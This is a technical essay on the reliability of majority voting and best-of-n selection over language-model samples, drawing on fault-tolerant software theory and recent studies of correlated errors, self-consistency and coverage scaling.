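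With a plurality vote, the floor is therefore the share of questions whose modal answer is wrong, leaving ties aside. This share can't be higher than the share of questions with θ of one half or more, because an answer with more than half the probability is always the modal answer, and it may be much lower. On the hard questions in the invented population, the correct answer has a probability of 0.1. If the remaining 0.9 is spread evenly over eighteen wrong answers, each has a probability of 0.05 and the floor is zero. If one wrong answer on each of these questions has a probability of 0.2, the floor stays at 2%.

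McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, had studied this problem for programs. They were concerned that earlier models had treated agreement between versions as proof of correctness. If a program can only output 0 or 1, for example, all the versions that are wrong will agree. They assumed that the versions fail independently and are all right with the same probability p, and that there are r possible outputs, with all the wrong ones equally likely. Each wrong output then has a probability of (1 − p)/(r − 1), which is less than p exactly when

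p > 1/r.

They proved that the reliability of a plurality vote approaches 1 as the number of versions grows above that threshold, and that extra versions make the system worse below it. With two possible outputs, the threshold is Condorcet's one half. With fifteen, as in the example with fourteen wrong answers, it is one in fifteen.

The assumption that wrong outputs are equally likely is the most favorable one, as McAllister and colleagues acknowledge. They simulated a vote among five versions, each right 95% of the time. With four possible outputs and equally likely wrong ones, the vote was right with probability 0.99994. They then raised the number of possible outputs to eleven but made one wrong output account for 99.91% of the failures. The probability dropped to 0.99884, the same as for a strict majority vote, and the failure rate was about nineteen times higher. Versions that failed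 nearly always gave the same wrong output, as they would if only two outputs were possible.

For a cautious estimate, McAllister and colleagues recommend assuming two possible outputs and using the versions' average reliability. In their simulations, ignoring differences in reliability between versions was safe because those differences made the vote more reliable than the average suggested. But ignoring differences between inputs can make the estimate too optimistic. In the invented population, putting the average failure rate into the independence formula gives the vote a failure rate of 1.3%, when the true rate is 4.9%.

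### The effective number of votes

People often summarize dependence between attempts with a single correlation and convert it into an effective number of votes. To see where the conversion comes from, score each sample 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. A single score has variance p(1 − p). The scores of two samples on the same question have covariance E[θ²] − p², which is Var(θ), so their correlation is

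ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)).

The average of N scores is the share of samples that fail, and its variance is p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. For M uncorrelated votes, the variance would be p(1 − p)/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) uses this formula in a study of voting on competition mathematics. At a correlation of 0.3, eight samples are worth only 2.6 independent votes. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is 3.3 at that correlation. The invented population has a correlation of 0.39, so three samples are worth 1.7 votes, 101 are worth 2.5, and no number of samples is worth more than 2.6.

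The formula matches only the variance of the vote share, so it does not set a limit on accuracy. The accuracy of a large vote depends on how many questions have a θ on each side of one half, and the correlation does not determine that. For example, a second population could have a θ of 0.432 on 15.7% of questions and zero on the rest. Its mean failure rate would also be 6.8% and its correlation 0.39, so the effective number of votes would be the same for every N. Its voting floor, however, would be zero, because no question has a θ above one half.

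| Samples in the vote | Effective votes | First population fails | Second population fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| 11 | 2.2 | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| 41 | 2.5 | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 101 | 2.5 | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Unlimited | 2.6 | 2.0% | 0% |

With three samples, voting removes over a quarter of the failures in the first population but only about 8% in the second. With 101 samples, the second population has the lower failure rate. Someone who knew only the mean and the correlation could not tell which population would benefit more from voting, or whether either failure rate had a floor. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture these differences, so they used a function defined on the inputs.

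Hardware engineers use a similar figure, the β-factor, which is the probability that when one channel of a redundant system fails, the others fail from the same cause. Littlewood reports estimates between 0.07 and 0.4. In his example, a two-out-of-three system has to fail less than once in a thousand demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail up to 1.8% of the time. A realistic allowance for common causes lowers that limit to 0.5%.

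Littlewood also questions whether β stays the same as components improve. If the improvements mostly remove failures peculiar to one channel, failures shared between channels will make up a growing proportion of those that remain. The correlation between samples can rise in the same way. Suppose a better model never fails on the easy questions in the first population but does no better on the rest. Its single-sample failure rate falls from 6.8% to 5%, while the correlation rises from 0.39 to 0.56. The failure rate for the vote of three barely improves, from 4.9% to 4.8%, because voting had already removed nearly all the failures that the better model avoids. The correlation measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the correlation for its successor.

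An estimate of ρ has to compare results across problems, because samples are independent once the problem is fixed and the dependence comes from variation between problems. Nitarach instead estimated ρ separately for each problem from the number of correct samples. All nineteen values were negative, and Nitarach concluded that there was no correlation left for more varied prompts to remove. But if v of the N samples are correct, and v/N also serves as the estimate of the model's accuracy on that problem, the formula reduces to −1/(N − 1) whatever v is. It gives −0.5 for three samples and −0.143 for eight, which are exactly the values Nitarach reports, so any model would have produced them.

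### Two different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies when all the attempts come from the same source, such as one population of programmers or one model with one prompt. Littlewood and Miller generalized it in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to cover different development methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the probabilities that versions produced by methods A and B fail on input x, the two versions both fail on x with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaging over inputs gives

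P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If each input is as hard for A as it is for B, the covariance equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative, in which case the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

Suppose the first invented population describes how hard each question is for A. B has the same mix of easy, moderate and hard questions, but no question is moderate or hard for both. Each fails 6.8% of the time. One sample from A and one from B then both fail on 0.23% of questions, half the 0.46% expected if their failures were independent. Two samples from A both fail on 2.9%.

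Mixing methods has an advantage even when the covariance is positive. The average of (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, and expanding it shows that

E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]) / 2.

The joint failure rate of a mixed pair is therefore no more than the average of the rates for an AA pair and a BB pair. If those two rates are equal, mixing can't increase joint failures. But if B is much worse than A, two attempts with A may be better. For example, a method that fails half the time on every question has zero covariance with any other method. Paired with A from the example above, it gives a joint failure rate of 3.4%, compared with 2.9% for two samples from A.

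These results are about both attempts failing, which is the right measure if one correct attempt is enough. But Littlewood and colleagues note that in a two-out-of-three vote, three different methods with the same failure rate can be worse than one method used three times. For example, suppose 6% of the inputs are divided into three equal groups. Methods A and B always fail on the first group, B and C on the second, and A and C on the third, and there are no other failures. Each method fails on 4% of inputs, and any two fail together on only 2%. But on every input in these groups, two of the three methods fail, so the vote fails on 6% of inputs, compared with 4% for any one method alone.

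Researchers have observed negative correlation, mostly in special circumstances. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller found positive correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative correlation in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived.

Bishop describes a less artificial case from a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for a nuclear reactor's protection system. In a follow-up study, researchers switched individual faults on and off and measured how often each pair caused failures on the same input. Some pairs did so far more often than independence predicts, and others far less often. In the pairs that rarely caused failures together, the faults were in two similar functions and affected a true-or-false value. One function's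 errors were always 1s and the other's were always 0s, so whichever value was correct, only one function could be wrong.

Such a mechanism is easy to recognize once the faults are found but hard to arrange in advance. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They thought it reasonable to expect different methods to have somewhat different but still positively correlated difficulty functions. A mixed pair would then usually do better than Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts, but worse than if its failures were independent.

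## Voting over samples from one model

More votes help on a question only if the model's most likely answer is correct. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent populations of inputs, but researchers can sample a language model as often as their budgets allow. Their results have differed greatly between school arithmetic, graduate-level science and a puzzle with a million steps.

In the first experiments, Wang and colleagues tested PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems. A single greedy answer was right about 56% of the time and a vote over 40 samples about 74% of the time, so voting removed roughly two fifths of the errors. Voting also improved the accuracy of the other three models they tested. The problems suited the method because the model could usually solve them and its mistakes could lead to many different wrong answers.

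### Why most questions can lose while the average gains

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tried voting on GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from two small models.

| Model | One sample right | Vote of 64 right | Questions on which voting lowers accuracy |
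|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

Voting raised average accuracy for both models even though it lowered accuracy on most questions. This can happen because the losses are mostly small and the gains can be large. If a model answers a question correctly with probability a, voting over many samples raises accuracy by nearly 1 − a when the correct answer is the model's most likely one, and lowers it by nearly a when it isn't. Hard questions have a low a, so voting can't lower accuracy on them by much.

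For example, suppose a model answers ten questions. On six of them, it gives the correct answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer more often. It is right 60% of the time on two others and always right on the last two. A single sample is therefore right 38% of the time on average. A vote over many samples gets the first six questions wrong and the other four right, for an accuracy of 40%. Voting lowers accuracy by 10 points on each of six questions and raises it by 40 points on each of two, so the average over all ten rises by 2 points.

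The count of harmed questions is therefore less alarming than it seems, because it mostly reflects how badly Qwen does on this test. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of questions, and voting counts as harmful on every one of those where a single sample is sometimes right. For someone who wants the best chance on a question drawn at random, the average is the better measure, and it slightly favors voting.

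Even that advantage is uncertain for Qwen. Bahuguna used 47 of the questions to form hypotheses and the other 151 to test them. Qwen scored 31.8% on the 151 with or without voting. The whole gain came from the 47, which happened to be easier. The published averages imply that voting raised accuracy on them from 42% to about 53%. Llama's results are less informative, because random guessing would score 25%. Bahuguna is the paper's sole author. A workshop accepted the first version, but no reviewer has seen the later additions.

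A better system would vote only where voting helps. Bahuguna estimated the possible benefit by using the correct answers to choose the best number of samples for each question. For Qwen, this would add about 10 to 12 points to the accuracy of a single sample, after correcting for choosing and scoring with the same data. A real system doesn't have the correct answers, so Bahuguna tried two substitutes.

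One was agreement among the first eight samples. If at least six gave the same answer, the system returned it. Otherwise it voted over 64 samples. This scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, a tenth of a point below always voting over 64. It saved computation, using only 40 to 46 samples per question on average, but it did not identify the questions where voting does harm.

The other was entropy, a measure of uncertainty in the model's prediction of the next token. The system averaged it over each sample's text and stopped after four samples if the average was low. Accuracy was again nearly the same as with plain voting. Bahuguna found that a typical response had about 600 tokens, only one of which stated the answer, so the average mainly reflected how predictable the prose was.

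However, neither system was likely to prevent the harm. Whatever the signal, both return the plurality answer, either from the first few samples or from all 64. When the most common answer is wrong, a single sample is usually better because it has some chance of being right, but neither system could switch to one.

### How far to trust agreement

People also use agreement as a measure of confidence, trusting an answer if most of the samples share it. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this on 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples for each question they were assigned. In the GPQA Diamond results below, "high agreement" means that at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer.

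| Model | High agreement | Vote wrong, overall | Vote wrong, at high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, had the most agreement among its samples, but that agreement was the weakest sign of a correct answer. Its chance of a wrong answer fell only from 52% overall to 48% when at least 40 of its 50 samples matched. For the mini model with step-by-step reasoning, the chance fell from 42% to 28% at the same level of agreement.

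Agreement was more informative on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on GPQA. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct vote ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. This is probably because wrong answers are less likely to match when there are 999 possible wrong answers than when there are only three, as on GPQA.

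Some of the agreement on GPQA came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, and the mini model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. The mini model chose the same answer text in every ordering on only 35% of the questions. It also chose the letter D too rarely, whichever answer it labeled. Fifty samples with the options in the same order share this kind of bias, so a vote can't remove it. With only 48 questions, the drops in accuracy are uncertain.

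Other weaknesses of the study are that Ding is its sole author and that nobody recorded which model versions the participants used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more often than the mini model's did, with average agreement of 89% and 82%. Each model's majority vote was right 48% of the time.

Stopping once a consensus appears can still save money. Ding calculated that a system that did this would have needed 20 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate. Early agreement predicts the result of the full vote, even when it is weak evidence that the result is correct.

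### Where wrong agreement comes from

Samples that are independent given the question can still agree on a wrong answer, because the question may make the model likely to give it. The samples in a run could also be linked in some other way. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes of agreement in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*.

They started with runs in which the plurality answer was wrong and measured agreement, the average share of samples that gave that answer. For each question, they estimated how often the model gives each answer, using only other runs of the same question. They then simulated independent draws with those probabilities and measured agreement in the simulated runs whose plurality answer was wrong. They call the ratio of simulated to actual agreement φ. If φ is 1, the question's answer probabilities account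 for all the agreement.

φ was close to 1 for each of five open-weights models on each of two benchmarks, with four runs of 32 samples per question. The previous section's model of sampling predicts this for one prompt and fixed settings.

Ding's GPT-4.1 data gave lower ratios, from 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and from 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the model or the data collection caused this. The data collection seems more likely, because Ding's participants wrote their own prompts, and different prompts give different answer probabilities. An average over other people's runs would then understate how strongly one person's prompt favored a particular answer. When Zhang and colleagues let the probabilities vary from run to run in the simulation, the gap reversed.

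Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, in which every sample makes the same mistake. They took a model's greedy answer to a question and drew fifteen more samples at a temperature of 0.5. If all sixteen answers meant the same thing and were wrong, they counted as a self-consistent error. Such an error nearly always means the wrong answer has a very high probability, since even an answer with a probability of 0.82 would appear in all fifteen samples only about 5% of the time.

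They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger share of the larger models' errors were therefore ones that voting could not correct, as in the previous section's example of a better model.

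Self-consistent errors are also hard to detect. Tan and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random error as more suspect than a random correct answer, so guessing scores 0.5. A detector that measures how much the samples vary in meaning scored 0.82 to 0.92 on ordinary errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost by definition, since self-consistent errors vary little between samples. Detectors trained on the model's internal activations also did worse, which is more surprising. They scored 0.86 to 0.96 on ordinary errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones.

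Most of this evidence comes from small open models or the GPT-4.1 family, and there is little on stronger models. Ding sampled three Claude models ten times on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, whereas the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions. But Opus's vote was right on only 58% of the 48 questions, which is suspiciously low given that Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, scored about 70% on the full set in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Ding thinks some of the questions are ambiguous or mislabeled, and a few bad questions can distort the results from a sample of 48.

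Bahuguna also cites a paper by a different Zhang and colleagues (2026), who put financial questions to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models were right about 90% of the time, but on 60% of their errors, at least 80% of their answers agreed. The researchers varied the wording of each question instead of sampling repeatedly from one prompt, so the study doesn't directly test self-consistency, but it suggests that much stronger models can still be consistently wrong.

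### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This could make voting more useful by giving the samples more ways to differ, or less useful by leading them all to the same mistake. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't show which effect reasoning has, because the two usually differ in training and size as well. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors*, a preprint by Asaad Althoubi, avoids this problem by using Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights.

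Althoubi tested Qwen3 at two sizes, 8 and 32 billion parameters, along with four other models. Each model answered each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times. Both Qwen3 sizes did this in two modes, which brought the total to 74,944 samples.

To measure how much the wrong answers bunch together, Althoubi defines a collision index. Suppose n samples on a problem are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a. The index is the probability that two wrong samples picked at random, without replacement, give the same answer:

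C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over all the wrong answers. If six samples are wrong and four of them say 12, one says 15 and one says 20, the index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. It would be 1 if all six agreed and 0 if all six differed. The index ignores correct samples, so it measures only how concentrated the errors are. The table gives its average over problems with at least two wrong samples.

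| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index is higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so two wrong samples would match about 11% of the time if every wrong option were equally likely. They matched about 60% of the time without reasoning and 75% or more with it.

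With reasoning on, the models make fewer errors, and those that remain may come from harder problems, where wrong answers coincide more often anyway. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, but the other nine all differed in the same direction, and the typical difference was 0.12 instead of 0.13.

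All ten differences are above zero, though only six clearly so. That would happen about once in a thousand tries if the comparisons were independent fair coin tosses, but they aren't independent, because they involve only two sets of weights. The consistent direction is still good evidence for Qwen3 at these sizes. It is less certain that the pattern holds for other families, because in the wider comparison two of the models without reasoning sometimes had a higher index than models with it.

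### Why voting gains about the same share

Voting should help less when wrong answers coincide more. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a vote over eight samples raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the four others, with Qwen3 counted in both groups. The smaller gain doesn't by itself show this effect, because the reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time and had far fewer errors to remove.

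Althoubi therefore divides the gain by the headroom, which is the accuracy still missing:

share of headroom captured = (accuracy with 8 samples − accuracy with 1) / (1 − accuracy with 1).

By this measure, voting captured 25% of the headroom on MATH-500 for both the reasoning models and the other models. On the other four benchmarks, it captured 16% for the reasoning models and 9% for the others. The group with more concentrated errors did not have a smaller share captured in either comparison.

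Reasoning changes which problems the model gets wrong. Althoubi calls a problem part of the "danger zone" if fewer than half of the samples are correct. The right answer can win the vote on these problems only if the wrong samples are split among different answers, while on other problems the vote almost always returns the right answer. Switching reasoning on shrank the danger zone in all ten comparisons, from 37% of problems to 14% on average.

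The figures for the 8B model on MATH-500 show how the two effects balance.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| One sample wrong | 15.6% | 5.2% |
| Problems in the danger zone | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| Vote of 8 wrong | 10.6% | 3.6% |
| Share of headroom captured | 32% | 31% |

With reasoning off, the vote fails on slightly fewer problems than the danger zone contains, so scattered errors must have let the correct answer win on some of them. With reasoning on, the vote fails on about as many problems as the zone contains, so there is little sign of this effect. But the zone is smaller relative to the model's error rate (3.4% against 5.2% with reasoning on, 11.4% against 15.6% with it off). More of the reasoning model's errors are occasional slips on problems it usually gets right, which voting removes best. This roughly offsets what the reasoning model loses inside the danger zone.

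A direct test of the loss inside the zone, where at least one sample is correct but fewer than half are, was inconclusive. Voting found the correct answer on 9.8% of these problems for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. With eight samples per problem, reasoning models had too few problems in the zone to measure the rate well.

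### Giving confident samples more weight

Plain voting counts every sample equally, however confident the model was. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that weighting votes by the probability of the text, one measure of confidence, made little difference. Althoubi tried a wider range of signals, including response length, the probability of the final answer, the number of hedging words, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Althoubi compared six signals and a trained combination of them with plain voting across eight models and five benchmarks, making 280 comparisons in total.

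None of the 280 tests showed a significant improvement from the weighted vote over the plain one after correction for the number of tests. Only five had a p-value below 0.05 before the correction, and about fourteen would be expected by chance. The tests had little power to detect a difference because the two votes gave the same result in 98.5% of cases. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56% of the time. There may be a small benefit, but on MATH-500, the largest benchmark, it averaged only 0.15 percentage points.

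Weights can change the result only when the vote is close or the weights are very unequal. To help, they must also favor correct samples over incorrect ones on the same question, which is harder than telling easy questions from hard ones. In Bahuguna's measurements, when a Qwen sample disagreed with the plurality, the model still typically gave the letter it wrote odds of at least 780 million to one over the next option. By that point the preceding text had practically determined the answer. Correct samples had slightly larger margins than incorrect ones across questions, but Bahuguna found no such difference between samples on the same question.

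In Althoubi's trained combination of signals for the 8B model, a high probability for the final answer counted in the answer's favor with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. A weighting rule tuned in one mode could therefore favor the wrong samples in the other. These results cover weighted votes among eight samples and don't rule out using a separate model to pick the best sample.

### A million steps without an error

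Voting has had its most impressive success on a task made up of many easy steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a single mistake spoils the solution.

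The program made separate calls to the model for every move. Each prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a strategy that always works, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The program kept sampling answers for each move until one had three more votes than any other. The run finished without an error.

The number of samples isn't fixed in advance under this rule. To see how reliable it is, suppose each sample gives the correct move with probability p and one particular wrong move with probability q = 1 − p, and voting stops when either is k votes ahead. Take any sequence of votes in which the correct move wins. If it contains m votes for the wrong move, it must contain m + k votes for the correct one, so its probability is pᵐ⁺ᵏqᵐ. Now swap every vote. The wrong move wins the new sequence, whose probability is pᵐqᵐ⁺ᵏ. The original is (p/q)ᵏ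 times as likely as the swapped one, whatever m is. Every sequence with a winner has a partner of this kind, so

P(correct wins) / P(wrong wins) = (p/q)ᵏ.

One of the two eventually wins with probability 1, which gives the formula Meyerson and colleagues use:

P(correct wins) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + qᵏ) = 1 / (1 + (q/p)ᵏ).

Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by about p/q, which is 999 if a sample is right 99.9% of the time, roughly the rate in the experiment.

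| Required lead, k | Chance of an error on one step | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in a thousand | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At this accuracy, a billion steps would need a lead of four. A lead of three takes just over three samples per step on average, because the first three nearly always agree.

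Voting has to be done on single moves. If each sample instead listed 10,000 moves at once, with the same 0.1% error rate on each move, only about one sample in 22,000 would be entirely correct. No practical number of samples would contain enough matching correct answers to vote on.

Meyerson and colleagues' calculation assumes that every step is equally difficult, but their data show that this isn't quite true. Under that assumption, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. They were both wrong on many more when the program accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Knight and Leveson had also found that their programs failed together more often than expected.

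Discarding suspicious replies reduced the problem. The error rate rose to around 10% once a reply passed about 700 tokens, apparently because the model had become confused. The program therefore discarded any reply that was over 750 tokens or in the wrong format and sampled another. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Before the full run, the researchers had tested a random 10,000 steps twice and found no step with an error both times. They took this as a sign that errors were sufficiently uncorrelated. But with an error rate near one in a thousand, the expected number of shared errors in 10,000 steps would be only 0.01 if errors were independent. Even if the expected number were ten times higher, the test would most likely have found none.

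The task was also favorable because the prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to apply it, and because a short conventional program can solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues chose it to isolate the ability to carry out instructions over a long task, and they leave planning largely to future work. Their result is strong evidence that voting can make an already reliable step extremely reliable, but it provides little evidence about steps the model often gets wrong.

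By the same formula, raising k on such steps makes the correct move less likely to win. If the correct move has a probability of 0.4 and a wrong move has 0.6, the correct move wins 40% of the time with k = 1, 23% with k = 3 and less than 2% with k = 10.

This also holds with more than two candidates. Suppose the correct move has probability a and some wrong move has a higher probability b. Whenever the correct move wins, it is at least k votes ahead of that wrong move. Swapping the votes for these two moves gives a sequence in which the wrong move wins, and this sequence is at least (b/a)ᵏ times as likely as the original. The wrong move is therefore more likely to win than the correct one for every k, and raising k increases its advantage.

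The exchange argument also applies when the correct move is the most likely one. The correct move's advantage over each wrong move then grows with the required lead k, even if its probability a is below one half. Requiring a larger lead can therefore make up for a model that is usually wrong, as long as its errors are spread across different moves. But in a task that allows no mistakes, a single step where the most likely answer is wrong is enough to make failure likely, and a larger lead makes it more so.

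## Picking one answer out of n

A vote returns the correct answer only if enough samples give it, whereas best-of-n needs just one correct sample, provided the selector picks it. The accuracy of best-of-n depends on coverage, the share of questions on which at least one of the n samples is correct, and on selection, how often the selector then picks a correct one. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the two separately and found that coverage kept rising long after selection had stopped improving.

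### Coverage

If a single sample fails on a question with probability θ, all n samples fail with probability θⁿ. Averaging over questions gives

coverage = 1 − E[θⁿ].

In the invented population of easy, moderate and hard questions, coverage (the share of questions with at least one correct sample) is 93.2% with one sample, 98.0% with three and 99.3% with ten. With two possible answers per question, majority voting can't exceed 98% accuracy. But one sample in ten is still correct on the hard questions, and best-of-n can select it.

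Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem. On programming contest problems, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% coverage with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. On 128 competition mathematics problems, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 82.9% coverage with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But more sampling doesn't help if the model never produces a correct answer. The Pythia models, an older open family, solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts.

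Brown and colleagues found that average coverage rises more and more slowly with n, roughly following a power law. This is surprising at first, because the chance that every sample fails on any one question falls much faster, exponentially with n. On a hard question with θ = 0.9, ten samples all fail 35% of the time and a hundred all fail only 0.003% of the time.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained this using the same data for the Pythia models. The failure rate on each problem did fall exponentially with the number of samples, but the problems differed enormously in difficulty. After many samples, nearly all the remaining failures come from problems where the chance of success is tiny.

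To see how this produces a power law, let s = 1 − θ be the probability that one sample succeeds. Suppose that for small s, the density of problems with success probability s is about C·s^(b−1), for some constants C and b. When n is large, (1 − s)ⁿ is close to e^(−ns), so the share of problems still unsolved is

E[(1 − s)ⁿ] ≈ ∫ C s^(b−1) e^(−ns) ds = C Γ(b) n^(−b),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity and Γ(b), the gamma function, doesn't depend on n. A small b means that many problems are extremely hard. If b is 0.3, for example, ten times as many samples only halve the unsolved share. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: if coverage follows a power law, the problems must have a tail of this shape. The invented population has no such tail, since even its hard questions have a 10% chance of success per sample, so its coverage quickly approaches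 100%.

The tail is hard to measure directly because a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts looks the same as an impossible one after 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a distribution of success probabilities that allows for problems too hard to measure, and use it to predict coverage at larger n. On synthetic data, their estimate of b had about a tenth of the relative error of the usual method, which fits a line to the coverage curve.

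High coverage can also come from guessing. On questions with four options, ten random guesses per question give 94% coverage. Brown and colleagues judged mathematics samples by the final answer alone, so they checked the reasoning by hand in 105 samples with correct answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on grade-school problems. The reasoning was sound in over 90% of them, including most of those from problems the model rarely solved. They also found that one problem's official answer was wrong.

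On the competition problems, which have no automatic checker, Brown and colleagues tried three ways to choose an answer: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose by over 15 points, but the method that improved most went from solving 40.5% of the problems to 41.4%. With 10,000 samples, 126 of the 128 problems had a correct answer among the samples, and that method chose a correct answer on about 53.

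### How selector errors limit accuracy

In a simple form of best-of-n, a program draws samples one at a time and returns the first one that the selector accepts. Suppose the selector accepts every correct answer and accepts a wrong one with probability a. Each draw is then correct with probability 1 − θ, wrong but accepted with probability θa, or rejected. After a rejection the program draws again with the same probabilities, so if it can continue as long as necessary,

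P(returned answer is wrong) = θa / (θa + 1 − θ).

The selector multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 1/a. It does this only once, however many samples the program draws, because further draws only replace rejected candidates and add no evidence about the one the selector accepts. With a = 0.05, the odds on a hard question rise from 1:9 to 20:9, so the returned answer is right 69% of the time. In voting on the million-step puzzle, by contrast, each extra vote of lead multiplied the odds again.

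The table applies this to the invented population, counting a question as failed if the program returns a wrong answer or runs out of samples. The last column is for a selector that shares the model's misconceptions. It accepts 80% of wrong answers on hard questions and 5% on other questions.

| Samples | Majority vote | Perfect selector | Accepts 5% of wrong answers | Accepts 80% on hard questions |
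|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 11 | 4.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 41 | 2.8% | 0.03% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Unlimited | 2.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

A selector with a 5% error rate cuts failures to about half the voting floor. If the selector shares the misconceptions, failures settle at 2.1%, slightly above the floor, and going beyond eleven samples makes practically no difference. A developer who had tested that selector only on easy and moderate questions would have measured a 5% error rate and expected a failure rate of 1.0%.

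Even a fairly poor selector can be useful. One that accepts a quarter of wrong answers on every kind of question gives a failure rate of 3.0%, less than half that of a single sample.

Drawing more samples also leaves fewer questions unanswered but lets through more wrong answers. With one draw, the 5% selector lets through a wrong answer on 0.34% of questions and leaves 6.5% unanswered. With unlimited draws, it answers every question but gets 0.97% wrong. That is worse if wrong answers are harmful and giving no answer is safe, as with the railway signals in Gothenburg that turned red when two programs disagreed.

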